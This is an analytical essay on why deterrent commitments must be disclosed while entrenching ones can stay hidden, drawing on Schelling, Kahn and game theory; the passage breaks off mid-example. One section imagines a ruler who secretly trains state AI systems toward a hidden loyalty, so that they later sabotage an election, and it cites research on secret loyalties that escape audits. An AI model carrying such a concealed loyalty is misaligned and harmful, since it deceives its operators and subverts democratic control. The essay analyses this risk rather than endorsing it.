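# Why Deterrent Commitments Must Be Revealed and Entrenching Commitments Can Stay Hidden

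## Two reasons to bind oneself in advance

Economists and military strategists use "commitment" to mean a step by which people give up some of their own later options or make those options less attractive. One common motive is to change what somebody else does, as when a government binds itself to nuclear retaliation in the hope that nobody will attack. Another is to control what happens later, perhaps after one's own death, as when the drafters of a constitution include a clause that an ordinary majority cannot change. Secrecy defeats the first purpose but not the second, because a threat cannot deter people who haven't heard of it, while a rule can bind future decisions even if nobody has noticed it.

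### A threat that nobody had heard of

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the President brings the Soviet ambassador into the war room to help stop them. The ambassador reveals that his country has a doomsday machine, a store of huge hydrogen bombs whose fallout would circle the earth for ninety-three years and kill all human and animal life. It will go off automatically if the attack succeeds or if anyone tries to disarm it.

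In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the President cannot see why anyone would build a doomsday machine that nobody can switch off. His scientific adviser, Dr. Strangelove, explains that deterrence is the art of producing fear "in the mind of the enemy", and that the machine is frightening because no human can call it off. But the whole point is lost if the machine is kept secret, so Strangelove asks why the Soviets did not tell the world. The Soviet ambassador replies that the premier loves surprises and that the announcement was due at the Party Congress on Monday.

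The Soviet leaders wanted to prevent an American attack, but the machine could deter Americans only if they knew about it, and none did. From the day the engineers switched it on, a single bomb on Soviet soil could end human life, and the Soviets had given up their power to prevent that. The general, who thought fluoridated water was a communist plot, might have attacked even if he had known about the machine. But a President who knew would presumably not have approved Plan R, an emergency plan that let base commanders order a nuclear strike on their own authority.

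Dan Lindley's teaching guide to the film, *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (2009), explains why the machine had to be automatic. Once a country has suffered a nuclear attack, it gains little or nothing by striking back, so an enemy may doubt that it would. Automatic retaliation removes that doubt because the country no longer has a choice. (Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had discussed such a machine in print in 1960.) This makes the premier's surprise worse than an oversight. He gave up the ability to stop the machine in order to convince the Americans that it would retaliate, but did not tell them it existed.

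### A plan that works in secret

Suppose a ruler's government relies on AI systems for tax collection, policing and military supply. He orders a few trusted engineers to train those systems toward a goal he chooses, such as keeping his party in power, and to leave this out of the documentation. After he dies, his successors take office believing they control the state. When they try to hold an open election, the systems fill the voter rolls with errors, send police late to the opposition's rallies, and advise every minister to delay the vote.

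This plan makes sense even if it is kept secret, though it is sinister and might fail for technical reasons. The ruler wanted the systems to behave in a certain way after his death, and they behave that way whether or not anyone expects it. Announcing the plan at the Party Congress could easily have ruined him, because ministers who heard it could have refused to install the systems, had other engineers retrain them, or got rid of him while he was still alive.

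Two publications from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raise the worry that the invented ruler illustrates. The essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that rulers have so far had limited control over the future because they die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent their goals after they are gone. AI could remove those limits, for example through machine-enforced constitutions or copies of a dictator's own mind. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, addresses motive, noting that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted stable influence over the future. Its main claim is that such influence will become feasible, not that anyone will achieve it.

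AI researchers call the secret part of the plan a *secret loyalty*, meaning an AI system's disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, undisclosed to the system's operators, auditors or users. Researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into models whose parameters anyone can download, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that these loyalties escape audits that examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Capturing a state would take far more than this, but a ruler would have an advantage over an outside saboteur. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* observes that the US executive branch has every incentive to check government AI for loyalty to the company that built it, but none to look for hidden objectives that favour the executive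 branch itself.

### Terms

The modern theory of commitment owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) describes the essence of the tactics that interested him as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In all his examples, the tactic works only if the other party understands that one's hands are tied. Otherwise, he noted, the sacrifice is "a needless surrender of flexibility", as it is for the premier in the film. Schelling later made the audience part of the concept itself. In a review of his *Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, the philosopher Iskra Fileva (2012) interprets him as holding that a commitment is behaviour whose defining aim is to influence what other people expect one to do.

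By that standard, the secretive ruler has made no commitment, because he hopes nobody's expectations will change. Under a wider definition that covers both him and the premier, a *commitment*, or precommitment, is a step someone takes now that removes or penalises their own later options. For example, a guest makes a commitment by handing over the car keys before the first drink.

The host might still give in to pleading at midnight. A *self-enforcing commitment* is one that a mechanism or standing incentives carry out without a new decision by its maker. A shopkeeper makes one by fitting the safe with a time lock that nobody can open until eight in the morning, even if the shopkeeper has second thoughts. Savings accounts that charge a penalty for early withdrawal are a gentler version that works through incentives. The doomsday machine is self-enforcing, and so are the ruler's AI systems,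 which is why his plan can outlive him.

A *deterrent commitment* is a commitment to respond harmfully to an act, made so that another party, called its *target*, will not perform the act. For example, a father tells his daughter in front of her brothers that she will lose her phone for a week if she comes home after midnight. Her brothers will hold him to it, so it would be embarrassing for him to let the matter drop. If nothing like this discouraged him from backing down, he would have made only a threat.

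An *entrenching commitment* is meant to protect a rule, power or set of values from later attempts to change it. For example, a grandmother might leave the family house in a trust whose terms forbid its sale. The terms bind her grandchildren even if they first learn of them when a lawyer reads the will.

An extremely successful entrenching commitment might bring about *value lock-in*, a state in which one set of values controls an institution or a civilisation for a very long time and nobody can in practice displace it. The phrase "in practice" leaves open how difficult change must be, because definitions differ on this. *What is lock-in* summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's definition as requiring that an ideology or value system take control of some or all of the world and persist for an extremely long time. The EA Forum entry *Value lock-in* is stricter, requiring that the values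 which determine the long-term future can no longer change. The philosopher Toby Ord speaks of key aspects of a civilisation's future that are "almost impossible to change".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use Ord's definition because it requires deciding who is able to make a change. An AI system designed to dislike a reform may be able to carry it out but never do so. The three instead define lock-in by probabilities. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. The 2025 Forethought essay also prefers this definition, because one of the central cases is a regime whose leaders could change course but won't. So "cannot in practice" is best read as "almost certainly will not".

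An entrenching commitment is an attempt to bring about lock-in, and most such attempts fall far short. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", as Forethought points out, lasted twelve years. Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it, if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying and values became stable.

### Working through belief and working directly

A commitment *works through belief* if it achieves its purpose only by changing what someone expects. It *works directly* if it achieves its purpose by changing what can or will happen, whatever anyone expects. One test is whether the commitment would still achieve its maker's purpose if it were fully in place but only the people who run it knew about it.

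A promise can be kept and still fail if its purpose depends on the other person believing it. In one of Fileva's illustrations, Fred promises to bring home a newspaper so that Jane, who is unwell, will stay indoors. Jane thinks Fred is absent-minded, so she goes out and buys one herself. Fred then remembers the newspaper and keeps his promise, but Jane has already gone out.

The same device can serve either purpose. Fileva also describes a woman, Gail, who throws a letter into the fireplace to convince Henry that she will not read it. If Henry never learns that she burned it, he will not be convinced. But if Gail wanted only to protect herself from knowing what was in the letter, burning it in an empty house would have worked just as well. The burning is irreversible in both cases, but it achieves the first purpose by changing what Henry believes and the second by directly preventing Gail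 from reading the letter.

Schelling makes a similar distinction about military force in *The Art of Commitment*. Fighting abroad is a military act, but persuading enemies or allies that one *would* fight abroad, despite heavy losses and great risk, takes more than military strength. A country must also have or acquire the intention to fight, and communicate it persuasively.

Schelling's own work moved from one side of this distinction to the other. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces how he first treated commitment as a way to control other people through their expectations. Then, from 1976 to 1982, he sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse and habitual behaviour, and he began to apply the same tactics to self-control. A smoker who wants to quit locks the cigarettes in a drawer and gives the key to a friend. This works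 without an audience, and if anything it works better when fewer people know about it, since the person most likely to go looking for the key is the same smoker a few days later. The ruler stands in much the same relation to his successors, who will want to undo what he has done and will find that harder the less they know about it.

### The argument

Put together, these distinctions suggest that the two kinds of commitment will not be equally visible:

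1. A deterrent commitment achieves its purpose only through its target's beliefs.
2. So its maker has reason to reveal it.
3. An entrenching commitment achieves its purpose directly.
4. Disclosing an entrenching commitment gives opponents a chance to stop it.
5. So its maker has reason to hide it.
6. So outsiders will tend to learn of deterrent commitments and to miss entrenching ones.

The argument depends on steps 1, 3 and 4; the other steps are inferred from them. Step 4 supports 5 only together with 3, because disclosure is risky for deterrers too. An enemy who learns of a doomsday machine may try to sabotage it or build a bigger one. The deterrer has to accept that risk because a hidden threat deters no one. Someone who entrenches a commitment risks opposition by disclosing it and, if 3 is right, gains nothing from the disclosure.

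"Has reason to" is deliberately weak. A stronger reason to keep quiet can outweigh a reason to reveal something, and people sometimes ignore their reasons, as the premier did. The outsiders in 6 are *outside observers*, parties with no privileged access to the actor's plans, systems or records. They include journalists, the general public and, for the most part, foreign governments. The claim is about what they will usually find, so a single secret deterrent or famous constitution does not refute it.

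Still, each premise has exceptions, some of them large. Opponents who learn of an entrenching commitment may be too weak to do anything about it, or may learn too late. Some entrenched rules hold only because judges, soldiers and citizens all know of them and expect one another to obey. Some threats are believable even if the country that would carry them out never states them; Schelling thought this was roughly true of a nation's readiness to defend its own territory. And the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for nuclear retaliation after a decapitating strike, which was less automatic than the one in the film. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), hardly anyone knew about it.

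## Why a threat deters only if its target knows of it

The idea that a commitment can work only through somebody else's beliefs comes from the theory of bargaining. Bargaining has lower stakes than nuclear war, and it is easier to see what a bargainer loses by keeping a commitment secret.

### A bet on the price of a house

Schelling imagined a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, from a seller who would accept much less. The buyer would like to pay $16,000. He can say that this is his limit, but the seller knows he would say so even if it weren't true. Schelling's answer was for the buyer to make it true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, but then the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him and he would have gained nothing.

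So he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $16,500 would now cost him $21,500 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, and any higher price would cost him even more. He shows the seller the agreement, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Now suppose the seller never hears about the bet. He thinks he is dealing with an ordinary buyer and holds out for $18,000. The buyer would have come out $2,000 ahead at that price if he hadn't made the bet, but now he would end up $3,000 behind. He has to walk away from a house he wanted because he needlessly gave up his flexibility, as Schelling warned.

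Revealing the bet to the seller is also risky. The third party wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling's remedy was for the buyer to bet with so many people that the seller could not afford to deal with them all. Hiding the bet would also stop the seller from approaching the third party, but it would not help lower the price.

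Unlike a bet, some commitments cannot even exist in secret, because only publicity makes it hard to back down. Schelling's example is a union that expects an offer of $1.60 an hour and wants $2. Its officials persuade the members that the company can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who settles for less must be incompetent. The officials then cannot accept less without risking their jobs, and the company can see this.

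Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the harm a leader would suffer from publicly making a threat and then backing down. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, explain that audience costs appeal to governments because a state incurs them only if it is challenged and gives way, whereas money spent on exercises and deployments is gone whatever happens. They add that there is more evidence that audience costs exist than that they are usually large enough to bind a government.

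### Kahn's machine

Unlike the house buyer, who commits himself to a price, someone who makes a threat commits himself to reacting in a way he would rather not. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1960), a man threatens to blow himself and his companion up unless the companion closes the window. The companion has no reason to believe him unless he has left himself no choice but to carry out the threat.

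Herman Kahn described an extreme case of this in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* later reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined the United States spending $10 billion on a device whose only purpose was to kill everyone on earth. Engineers would put it out of the enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and wire it to a computer connected to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. Apart from the risk of coding errors, which Kahn considered an important problem, this seemed the ideal way to deter a direct attack, because Khrushchev could not order one without killing himself and the whole Soviet population.

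Kahn then adapted the machine to deter lesser provocations and called the result the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The computer would receive detailed information about world affairs, and the United States would write a criminal code listing everything the Soviets must not do. The Americans would then tell the Soviets that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn included this step as a matter of course. A Soviet planner might guess that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation, but nobody could guess the contents of a long and detailed code.

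Kahn did not want anyone to build either machine. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's work on nuclear strategy, lists the six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine would do well on several of these. It would be frightening, and an enemy who knew how it worked would have good reason to find it persuasive. Ellsberg, in *Omnicide*, recalls that Kahn, his former colleague at RAND, thought it would be relatively cheap and take less than ten years to build.

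Deterrence can fail, and the machine would then kill too many people, with no one able to intervene. Kahn doubted that giving officials a reliable switch would help much, because neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the entire world. An enemy might also find the machine more provocative than almost anything short of an attack. Kahn believed that most decision-makers, if they had to choose, would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine.

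These are objections to having the machine, but Kahn accepted that it would give deterrence the best possible chance of working. A secret machine would have the same dangers without that advantage.

### What secrecy costs the defender

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the attacker's knowledge. Suppose a country is thinking of attacking its neighbour. It gains 10 if the neighbour does not retaliate, loses 100 if the neighbour does, and gets 0 if it stays at home. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to retaliation. The attack is then worth, on average,

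10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This is positive as long as *p* is below 10/110, or about 9%. So the defender can deter the attack by convincing the attacker that there is a one in ten chance of retaliation. If the attacker would lose 1,000 from retaliation instead of 100, a one in a hundred chance would be enough. Schelling noted in the 1956 essay that a threat cannot be too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe.

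The formula contains only the attacker's beliefs, so the device's actual reliability affects the attacker's decision only through what the attacker has learned about it.

An attack lowers the defender's payoff by 50, and installing a device that retaliates automatically lowers it by 2. Retaliation repairs none of the damage. Suppose an attacker who knows of no device expects no retaliation, and so attacks.

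| Defender's choice | If the attack comes | If no attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| No device | −50 | 0 |
| Secret device | −52 | −2 |
| Known, reliable device | does not arise | −2 |

If the attacker knows about the device, it doesn't attack, and the defender's payoff is −2 instead of −50. A secret device can't affect the attacker's decision. If the attacker was going to attack, it still does, and the defender gets −52 instead of −50. If the attacker was going to stay at home anyway, because it was busy elsewhere or wrongly suspected that a device already existed, the defender gets −2 instead of 0. The defender is 2 worse off in both cases, so not building the device is always better than building it in secret. Game theorists call this *dominance*, meaning that one choice beats another whatever the other player does.

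The exact numbers don't matter much. A known device is worth its price if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 2/50, or 4 percentage points. A secret device doesn't lower that chance, so it wouldn't be worth building even at a much lower price.

The argument assumes that the defender wants the device only for deterrence. A government might value revenge for its own sake, or hope that its strike would destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired, and so could have a reason other than deterrence to build the device secretly. The argument also assumes that the device stays secret. Leaks and half-reliable intelligence make the problem harder, because the attacker's beliefs may then depend a little on what the defender has built.

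Telling the target is necessary but may not be sufficient. *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (2019) defines a credible commitment as one where a player tells the other, directly or indirectly, what it will do, and the other has rational grounds to believe it. Its example is the Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which is little known and so does not obviously meet the first requirement.

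Simulations provide some evidence on the second requirement. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted language models against one another in nuclear crises and examined the responses to 268 nuclear-level actions. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and crossing a nuclear threshold led to counter-escalation more often than not. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the threatening side had already shown that it would follow through. Language models may not behave as governments would, and none of these threats came from a machine that its owner could not stop. Still, the opponents knew they were facing nuclear weapons, and this was rarely enough to make them back down.

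### The race to commit first

If a visible commitment can force the other side to give way, both sides will want to make one, and whoever commits first has the advantage. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart."

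Then he supposed that they had to bargain by letter. Each letter binds its author as soon as he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. If the two letters cross in the post, the buyer cannot pay more than $16,000 and the seller cannot take less than $19,000. There is no sale, although both would have been happy with $17,500. Each man's irrevocable commitment has done him no good because the other had not heard of it before he signed his own.

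The delay also gives people a reason to be hard to reach. If the seller is in the mountains and cannot receive letters, the buyer's commitment cannot stop him from making his own. A buyer who knows this may decide not to sign. Similarly, someone who expects a threat can sometimes prevent it by cutting off communication. A kidnapper needs friends or relatives who can receive the ransom demand, so Schelling suggested, not very seriously, a law that would confine all of them as soon as a kidnapping occurred. This works only if the kidnapper knows about it beforehand, because being unreachable does not help the target once somebody has committed himself to a threat.

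Kahn expected something similar to the crossed letters to happen with doomsday machines. The Soviets would rush to build their own, and both sides would race to publish a code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. If both governments switched on their machines before reading the other's code, each would already have violated the other's, and everyone would die.

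*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. In one two-player game, the second player chooses whether to give the first a coin, and the first then chooses whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the second player keeps the coin because the first would never carry out a threat of annihilation. But if the first player can commit in advance to automatic annihilation unless the second gives up the coin, the second gives it up.

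Landis and Schwartzbach's other illustration is the British *letters of last resort*, in which each new prime minister secretly tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Even the possibility that a letter orders retaliation should deter enemies somewhat, but the full logic of commitment applies only if they know what the letter says. Suppose enemy spies will certainly read the letter, and the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter orders retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on the attack, or forbid it and leave Britain vulnerable. If Britain had committed first, it could have announced that it would attack pre-emptively unless its enemies renounced retaliation, and that it would renounce retaliation if they did.

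So others can also exploit a commitment that they can read. Landis and Schwartzbach mainly study *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that run without their creators' control and whose contents are usually public. A party that wants to use such a program as a threat needs the others to be able to read it. The party's best protection against a rival's threat is to commit first.

### Knowing what sets it off

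An attacker who knows that the device exists and is sure that it works, but has no idea what triggers it, would not be deterred. The economist Roger Myerson (2018) explains why in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*. The deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after the forbidden act minus the probability of the same punishment without it, so a threat does not deter people who expect to be punished whatever they do.

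The attack example can take this into account. Retaliation turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 100, so it does 110 worth of damage. Let *r* be the probability, as the attacker sees it, that the device will do the same damage even if there is no attack. Staying at home is then worth −110*r*, and attacking is still worth 10 − 110*p*. The attacker stays at home only if

*p* − *r* > 10/110.

The earlier calculation assumed that *r* was zero. When *r* is higher, the threshold of about 9% applies to the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose the attacker thinks the device is 95% likely to go off after an attack and 90% likely to go off without one. It attacks, because attacking is worth −94.5 and not attacking is worth −99. A much less reliable device, with probabilities of 20% and 5%, would deter the attacker, which would expect to lose 12 by attacking and only 5.5 by not attacking.

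Myerson concludes that deterrence requires credible restraint as well as credible resolve. If adversaries think that giving way will only bring new demands, they may prefer to fight now. He expects weak countries to have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, and powerful countries to have more trouble convincing others of their restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an extreme case of the restraint problem, in which AI gives the United States a decisive military advantage. The paper discusses how the country could credibly commit not to "trample" its adversaries, for example by making it difficult or impossible for itself to do so.

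A hidden trigger has much the same effect as a lack of restraint. If the neighbour has announced only that its device will go off "in certain circumstances", the attacker cannot tell whether it would be safer to invade, to send spies or to do nothing. A mistaken belief about the trigger may be even worse. An attacker might think that a doomsday machine responds to five bombs, as Kahn's would, when it responds to one, as the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* does. The attacker might then drop a single bomb as a warning and end the world, even though the defender had announced the device and the attacker believed in it.

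In 1956, Schelling advised attaching threats to acts that everyone can see, even if the line has to be somewhat arbitrary. It may be necessary, for instance, to punish people for carrying weapons instead of for using them. He gave the example of a threat that lacked such a line. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, declared that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to the others. The plan was not very convincing because the agency had not worked out what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone.

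President Kennedy was more specific on 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. He said that if anyone fired a nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere, the United States would treat it as a Soviet attack on itself and retaliate fully against the Soviet Union. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that this probably contradicted Kennedy's own policy of keeping the response in proportion to the provocation, but still considers the threat "not entirely incredible". Soviet leaders knew which act would set off the response and roughly how large it would be.

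Myerson is warier of exact conditions, because an adversary may find a way to satisfy them that is just as harmful as the behaviour they were meant to prevent. Under Kahn's rule, for example, an enemy could drop four bombs. Myerson would rather state general principles and let sympathetic observers judge whether an adversary has respected them. He would also keep the time and place of a military response secret, but not its size. This is sensible advice for a government, which can listen to outside opinion before it acts. An automatic device cannot, so its designers have to choose the trigger in advance and the target has to learn what it is.

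Sometimes the target cannot interpret what it sees without knowing the rule behind it. Sawada and colleagues propose that a state should commit itself, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, to a rule for which costly military measures it will take at each level of resolve. It could do this by law or with an automated system, and it would remain free to fight or back down. Because the rule gives the measures their meaning, even a cheap measure would work as a signal. If the state is likely to turn out highly resolved, the best rule saves money by having it act only when its resolve is low. An adversary who knows the rule will then take inaction as a sign that the state would fight, but one who does not know it may mistake inaction for weakness and attack.

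## Whether a commitment nobody can observe still has strategic value

A target usually sees a commitment imperfectly, because governments rely on satellite photographs and informers and sometimes draw the wrong conclusions. Since the 1990s, game theorists have worked out what happens to a commitment when the other side sees it badly, must spend resources to see it, or cannot see it at all. Most of their results support the premise that deterrence needs an informed target, but in some cases a commitment works even though no outsider has seen it.

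### Moving first in full view

Economists usually assume that a person who commits moves first and that the other party sees exactly what he did. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) kept the first assumption but relaxed the second. He found that the advantage of committing disappears entirely if the second mover observes the first move even slightly imperfectly.

His example has a leader and a follower with two options each. We can picture an established firm that builds either a large plant or a small one, and a rival that either gives way or competes. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs, with the leader's first:

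| | Rival gives way | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader builds small | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader builds small, because that earns it 1 more whatever the rival does. The rival expects this and competes, which earns it 4 instead of 3. The leader also gets 4.

Now suppose the leader builds first and the rival can see the plant. If the plant is large, the rival gives way, because it gets 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5. If it is small, the rival competes and the leader gets 4. So the leader builds a large plant and ends up 1 better off than before. As with Schelling's house buyer, the advantage comes from giving up an option. Once the rival has given way, the leader would earn 6 with a small plant, but it can no longer switch.

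Suppose instead that the rival relies on a scout who misreports the plant's size 5% of the time. If the leader were certain to build large, the rival would know this, so it would treat any report of a small plant as a mistake and give way anyway. But then the leader could build a small plant and earn 6, because the rival would disbelieve the scout's correct report. The leader therefore can't be certain to build large.

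A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans that no player would want to change alone. In the only equilibrium where both firms act predictably, the leader builds small and the rival competes whatever the scout reports. The scout would be just as useless to the leader with an error rate of one in a million instead of 5%.

### The reply from mixed strategies

This result is strange because it makes a nearly perfect view of the commitment no more useful than no view at all. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that it depends on leaving out *mixed strategies*, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If these are allowed, there is always an equilibrium close to the one that a perfect view would produce.

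Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the formulas for a similar game, and they also hold for Bagwell's payoffs. If the scout is wrong with probability ε, the leader builds large with probability 1 − ε. The rival always gives way after a report of a large plant. After a report of a small one, it gives way with probability

(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε).

With 5% noise, the leader builds large 95% of the time. A report of a small plant is then as likely to be false (95% × 5%) as true (5% × 95%). At even odds, the rival is indifferent between competing and giving way, so it is willing to give way 44.4% of the time. If the leader builds large, it gets 5 unless the scout is wrong and the rival competes. That happens about 2.8% of the time and lowers the leader's payoff by 2, so its average payoff is about 4.94. Building small gives it the same average, so it is willing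 to randomise.

So the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage. The rival has a reason to listen to the scout because the leader sometimes builds small. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the scout is right at least three times out of four. At that limit the leader's average payoff falls to 4.5, which still preserves half of what it could gain if the rival had a perfect view.

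But Bagwell's equilibrium still exists, as does a third in which the leader builds large only 5% of the time and earns about 4.06. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of which equilibrium rational players would choose, and under it they choose the one that favours the leader. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found an earlier version of this theory unusual because it rules out an equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating and keeps one in which the players are merely indifferent.

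Huck and Müller tested this question on economics students in Berlin. Twenty pairs played with no noise, twenty with 1% noise and twenty with 10%, for five rounds with changing partners. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders committed themselves in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. These numbers should have fallen if Bagwell's prediction described how people behave. But the students learned what followers would do by playing several times for small sums, and a government facing a nuclear threat has no such chance to learn.

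The reply carries over to most games with more than two players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that, except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation can still be closely approximated when observation is slightly noisy. But the reply fails in a case described by Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, where leaders must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price before they can act. No mixed equilibrium in this case comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

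### Paying to look

Sometimes the follower can observe the commitment perfectly, but only at a cost. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if looking were impossible. If the rival is already certain that the plant is large, it would learn nothing from a visit, so it doesn't pay for one. The leader foresees this and builds a small plant.

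The same reasoning applies to missile silos. A government should not be certain that its neighbour's silos are full, because if it were certain, it would not pay spies to check, and the neighbour could save money by leaving them empty.

Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object more broadly that both Bagwell's result and Morgan and Várdy's require a follower who is certain what the leader will do. Real followers are unsure about a leader's preferences, beliefs and good sense, so they will pay to look and will take what they see seriously. I think this is right about most military commitments, because governments can't deduce each other's arsenals and spend heavily on intelligence to learn about them.

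Their own example shows how a commitment can influence someone who hasn't seen it. A leading firm earns 7 if it commits to a high output and its rival gives way, 6 if it doesn't commit and the rival doesn't give way, and 10 if it doesn't commit but the rival gives way anyway. The rival sees the leader's choice with probability *p*, and the leader never learns whether the rival saw it.

Suppose the rival gives way if it sees the commitment or isn't looking. A leader who skips the commitment then earns 6 if the rival is looking and 10 if it isn't. If the rival is looking with probability *p*, that averages 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is no more than the 7 the leader earns by committing as long as *p* is at least 3/4. So the leader commits, and a rival that wasn't looking is right to assume that it did.

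Here a three-in-four chance of being observed gives the leader the same advantage as certain observation, whereas in Bagwell's game an error rate of one in a million can eliminate that advantage. The rival here either sees the leader's actual move or knows that it has seen nothing, so it never has reason to dismiss an unexpected report as an error.

### Threats that cost nothing to hold

A large plant costs its owner money whether or not the rival gives way. A threat can be cheaper because the person making it has to carry it out only if someone defies him.

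Adolph and Wolfstetter study a monopolist's threat to start a price war against any newcomer. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets, say, 2. If it enters and the monopolist shares the market, the newcomer gains 0.5 and the monopolist gets 0. If it enters and the monopolist starts a price war, the newcomer loses 0.5 and the monopolist loses 1. In this example, the monopolist can secretly bind itself to fight, at no cost, before the newcomer decides.

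This game has two equilibria when the firms play it once. In one, the newcomer expects no fight and enters, and the monopolist has not bound itself to fight. In the other, the newcomer expects a fight and stays out, and the monopolist has bound itself. The commitment in the second equilibrium deters entry even though nobody outside the monopolist has seen it. The monopolist has no reason to drop its plan to fight, because the plan costs it nothing if no newcomer enters.

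But this is an unreliable way to deter anyone. The monopolist cannot move the newcomer from the first expectation to the second by binding itself, since the newcomer won't notice. If there is even a small chance that a newcomer will enter by mistake anyway, the monopolist does slightly better without the plan, because fighting would cost it 1 and sharing nothing.

If the plan costs anything to set up, the second equilibrium disappears. In the attack example, an attacker who understands the defender's position can work out that a secret device would be a waste of money, infer that there isn't one, and attack without inspecting anything.

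A hidden disposition to fight can deter newcomers if the same monopolist faces them in one town after another. Adolph and Wolfstetter start from a model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in which there is a small chance that the monopolist is a firm that always fights. Even an ordinary monopolist then has reason to fight early, so that later newcomers will take it for such a firm. As a result, almost all newcomers stay out until the last few towns. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts suggested that the disposition might come from an earlier commitment, such as a contract that rewards managers for price wars.

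Adolph and Wolfstetter asked whether a monopolist that could secretly commit to a plan for fighting newcomers would choose to. They concluded that it wouldn't, on fairly mild assumptions about what newcomers infer. After the last town where the plan calls for a fight, newcomers will enter every remaining town whatever happens, so that last fight is worth planning only if it keeps out the newcomer in that town. But an ordinary monopolist will have imitated a committed one up to this point, so the newcomer has learned nothing about which it faces. It enters because committed monopolists are too rare to deter it.

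The planned fight is therefore pointless, and the monopolist would leave it out. The same reasoning then removes the fight before it, and so on back to the first town, so every newcomer enters and the monopolist fights none of them. The same result holds when newcomers see the plan with a small chance of error, although the proof does not allow plans that involve randomising, which van Damme and Hurkens used in their reply to Bagwell.

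So a person can gain a reputation for ferocity more easily from a temperament that rivals only suspect than from a decision that a sensible person would not have made in secret.

### Agents with secret contracts

People often commit themselves by handing a decision to someone with different incentives. Owners hire managers and athletes hire agents, and outsiders rarely see the contracts. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, ask whether such a contract can still work as a commitment.

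In one example, a man proposes how to share $6 with a woman. He can offer her $1 and keep $5, or offer her $5 and keep $1. If she refuses, neither gets anything. She would accept $1, since it is better than nothing, so he offers $1.

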